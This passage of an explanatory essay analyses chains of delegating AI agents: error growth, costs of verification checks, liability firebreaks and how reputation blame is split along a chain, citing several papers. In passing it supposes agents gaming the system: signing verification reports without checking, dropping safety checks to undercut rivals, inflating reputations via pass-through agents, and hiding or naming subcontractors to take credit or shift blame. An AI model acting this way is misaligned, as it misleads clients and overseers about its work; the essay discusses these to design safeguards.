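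Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked independently, and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator that checked their work. These numbers are estimates, based on token use, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how often teams failed. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, and the error measure did not significantly predict performance once the analysis allowed for other features of the teams. The results fit the idea that checking contains errors, but they are weak evidence for how much.

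*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examines cost rather than errors. In its software-building experiments, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use, which is what a client pays for, kept rising in larger teams.

None of these systems was a market. Researchers assigned the work, and no agent charged a price or had a reputation to protect. Laban and colleagues used the same model for every edit in a sequence, and Kim and colleagues mostly tested teams working side by side, not long chains. A chain in a real market could do better, because a hirer can drop a bad contractor, or worse, because a contractor can profit from cutting corners.

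### When checking costs more than it saves

The framework's checks may cost more than the task is worth. In a three-link chain for the invoice job, a 50-cent check at every link costs $1.50. The checks lower the failure rate from 14.3% to 3.0%, which saves $1.13 on average when a failure costs $10. They lose money unless a failure costs more than about $13.

If a single check at the end could catch the same 80% of failures, it would do better, costing 50 cents and lowering the failure rate to 2.9%. Earlier checks make sense when the final client can't see the problem or when a late correction means redoing the whole job. For example, the agent that hired the handwriting specialist has the eleven pages, while the final client may look only at the table.

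Tomašev and colleagues accept the objection for small tasks. They propose that agents skip the full procedure for tasks below a "complexity floor", meaning those that are short, predictable and unimportant. Above it, clients could choose cheap delegation for routine work or expensive, thoroughly checked delegation for critical work.

"Intelligent AI Delegation" acknowledges that this choice creates two further problems. Users with little money may end up with unreliable agents, and contractors may drop safety checks to undercut their rivals. It proposes a minimum level of reliability for everyone, and compulsory checks for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data. An open market would need someone with the power to enforce these rules, and the paper doesn't specify who.

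### Who pays when a subcontractor fails

Suppose the bookkeeping agent hires the invoice contractor, which hires the handwriting specialist, and the specialist misreads the pages. The bookkeeping agent has no contract with the specialist, so under the framework it claims its $10 loss from the invoice contractor. The contractor is liable even though the specialist made the mistake, but it can then try to recover the money from the specialist.

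The invoice contractor also has to check the specialist's work and send a signed report on it up the chain. The bookkeeping agent then checks the contractor's own work and whether the contractor properly checked the specialist's, so it doesn't have to monitor an agent it has no dealings with. But the signature proves only who wrote the report, and a lazy contractor could sign without reading the specialist's work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify how contractors monitor their suppliers.

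It may be impossible to assign responsibility in a chain of ten agents, because a person can't audit the subcontractor of a subcontractor. Tomašev and colleagues warn of an "accountability vacuum" and propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. A permanent log would also record who delegated what to whom.

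The log alone wouldn't settle many disputes, because it shows who hired whom but may not show where the error occurred if every intermediate result looked plausible. Full liability works even then, because someone has already agreed to pay. But an agent that insures an unchecked three-link chain against a $10 loss should expect to pay out $1.43 a job, most of the $2 fee. The agent also needs a deposit, or an owner that the client can pursue.

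Tomašev and colleagues note that a human principal who receives too many requests for approval starts to approve them without much thought. They also warn against placing people in a chain merely to take the blame for decisions they don't control.

### Who loses reputation

Compensation can pass from one contract to the next, but a reputation system has to set how much a failure counts against each agent. In *Sub-delegation and Trust*, Burnett and Oren (2012) give an example in which Alice asks Bob to book a hotel, Bob asks Charlie, and Charlie asks Debbie, who books a bad one. Their intuition is that Debbie deserves the most blame and Bob the least.

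They compared six ways of dividing the blame. The table applies each one to Beta scores, assuming that each of the three agents has eight good results and no bad ones, which gives a starting score of 0.90. For the rules with rising or falling shares, it uses invented shares of one half, one third and one sixth.

| How the failure counts | Bob | Charlie | Debbie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All against the first agent | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
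| All against the last agent | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Equal shares | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Shares that fall along the chain | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Shares that rise along the chain | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| In full against everyone | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

If Alice hired only agents above 0.85, as the bookkeeping agent does, one bad hotel would rule out all three under full blame but none under the shared rules.

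Burnett and Oren tested the rules in a simulated network where agents could do a task, pass it on or decline it. Falling shares of blame and full blame for everyone gave the best overall results, which goes against their intuition about the hotel. Under both rules, the agent the client hired directly gets much of the blame, and the agents below it get at least some. That may be why the rules work, since the client has to decide whether to hire the same agent again and may later meet the others too.

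Full weighting unfairly penalizes intermediaries for failed jobs, and it lets an owner use successful jobs to build reputations for agents that did none of the work. If one owner runs four agents that pass every job down to the last, which does it well, all four have a score of 0.86 after five jobs. That clears the bookkeeping agent's threshold, although three of them only passed the jobs on. If the credit is instead split along the chain in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the first agent needs 12 jobs to clear the threshold. Burnett and Oren prefer decreasing shares for this reason. But the agent that does the work then needs 47 jobs, so the rule disadvantages honest specialists at the end of a chain.

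The DeepMind framework could allow the same trick again. After each successful job, every hirer signs a credential for its own contractor, so a job that passes through four agents produces four credentials. A client counting these credentials would have to recognise that they all refer to the same job.

Ignoring the chain can also mislead a client, as *Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation* (Oren, 2023) shows with a small example. A client can hire contractor B, which passes its work to D or E, or contractor C, which always uses F. D succeeds 40% of the time, E 95% and F 80%. B happens to use D for its first job and fails, while C succeeds. A client that scores only B and C now prefers C and may never discover E, the most reliable agent.

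Oren's remedy is to score the agents that do the work and judge each contractor by the agents it can reach. In simulations with 10, 20 and 50 agents, this consistently improved Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each candidate. It didn't help every selection method, and it made almost no difference in networks where agents had few subcontractors to choose from.

Both papers assume that agents can see who did each job. Oren points out that a real contractor may hide its subcontractor after a success to take the credit, and name it after a failure to shift the blame. A client could prevent this by requiring contractors to name their subcontractors before the work starts, when the outcome is still unknown.
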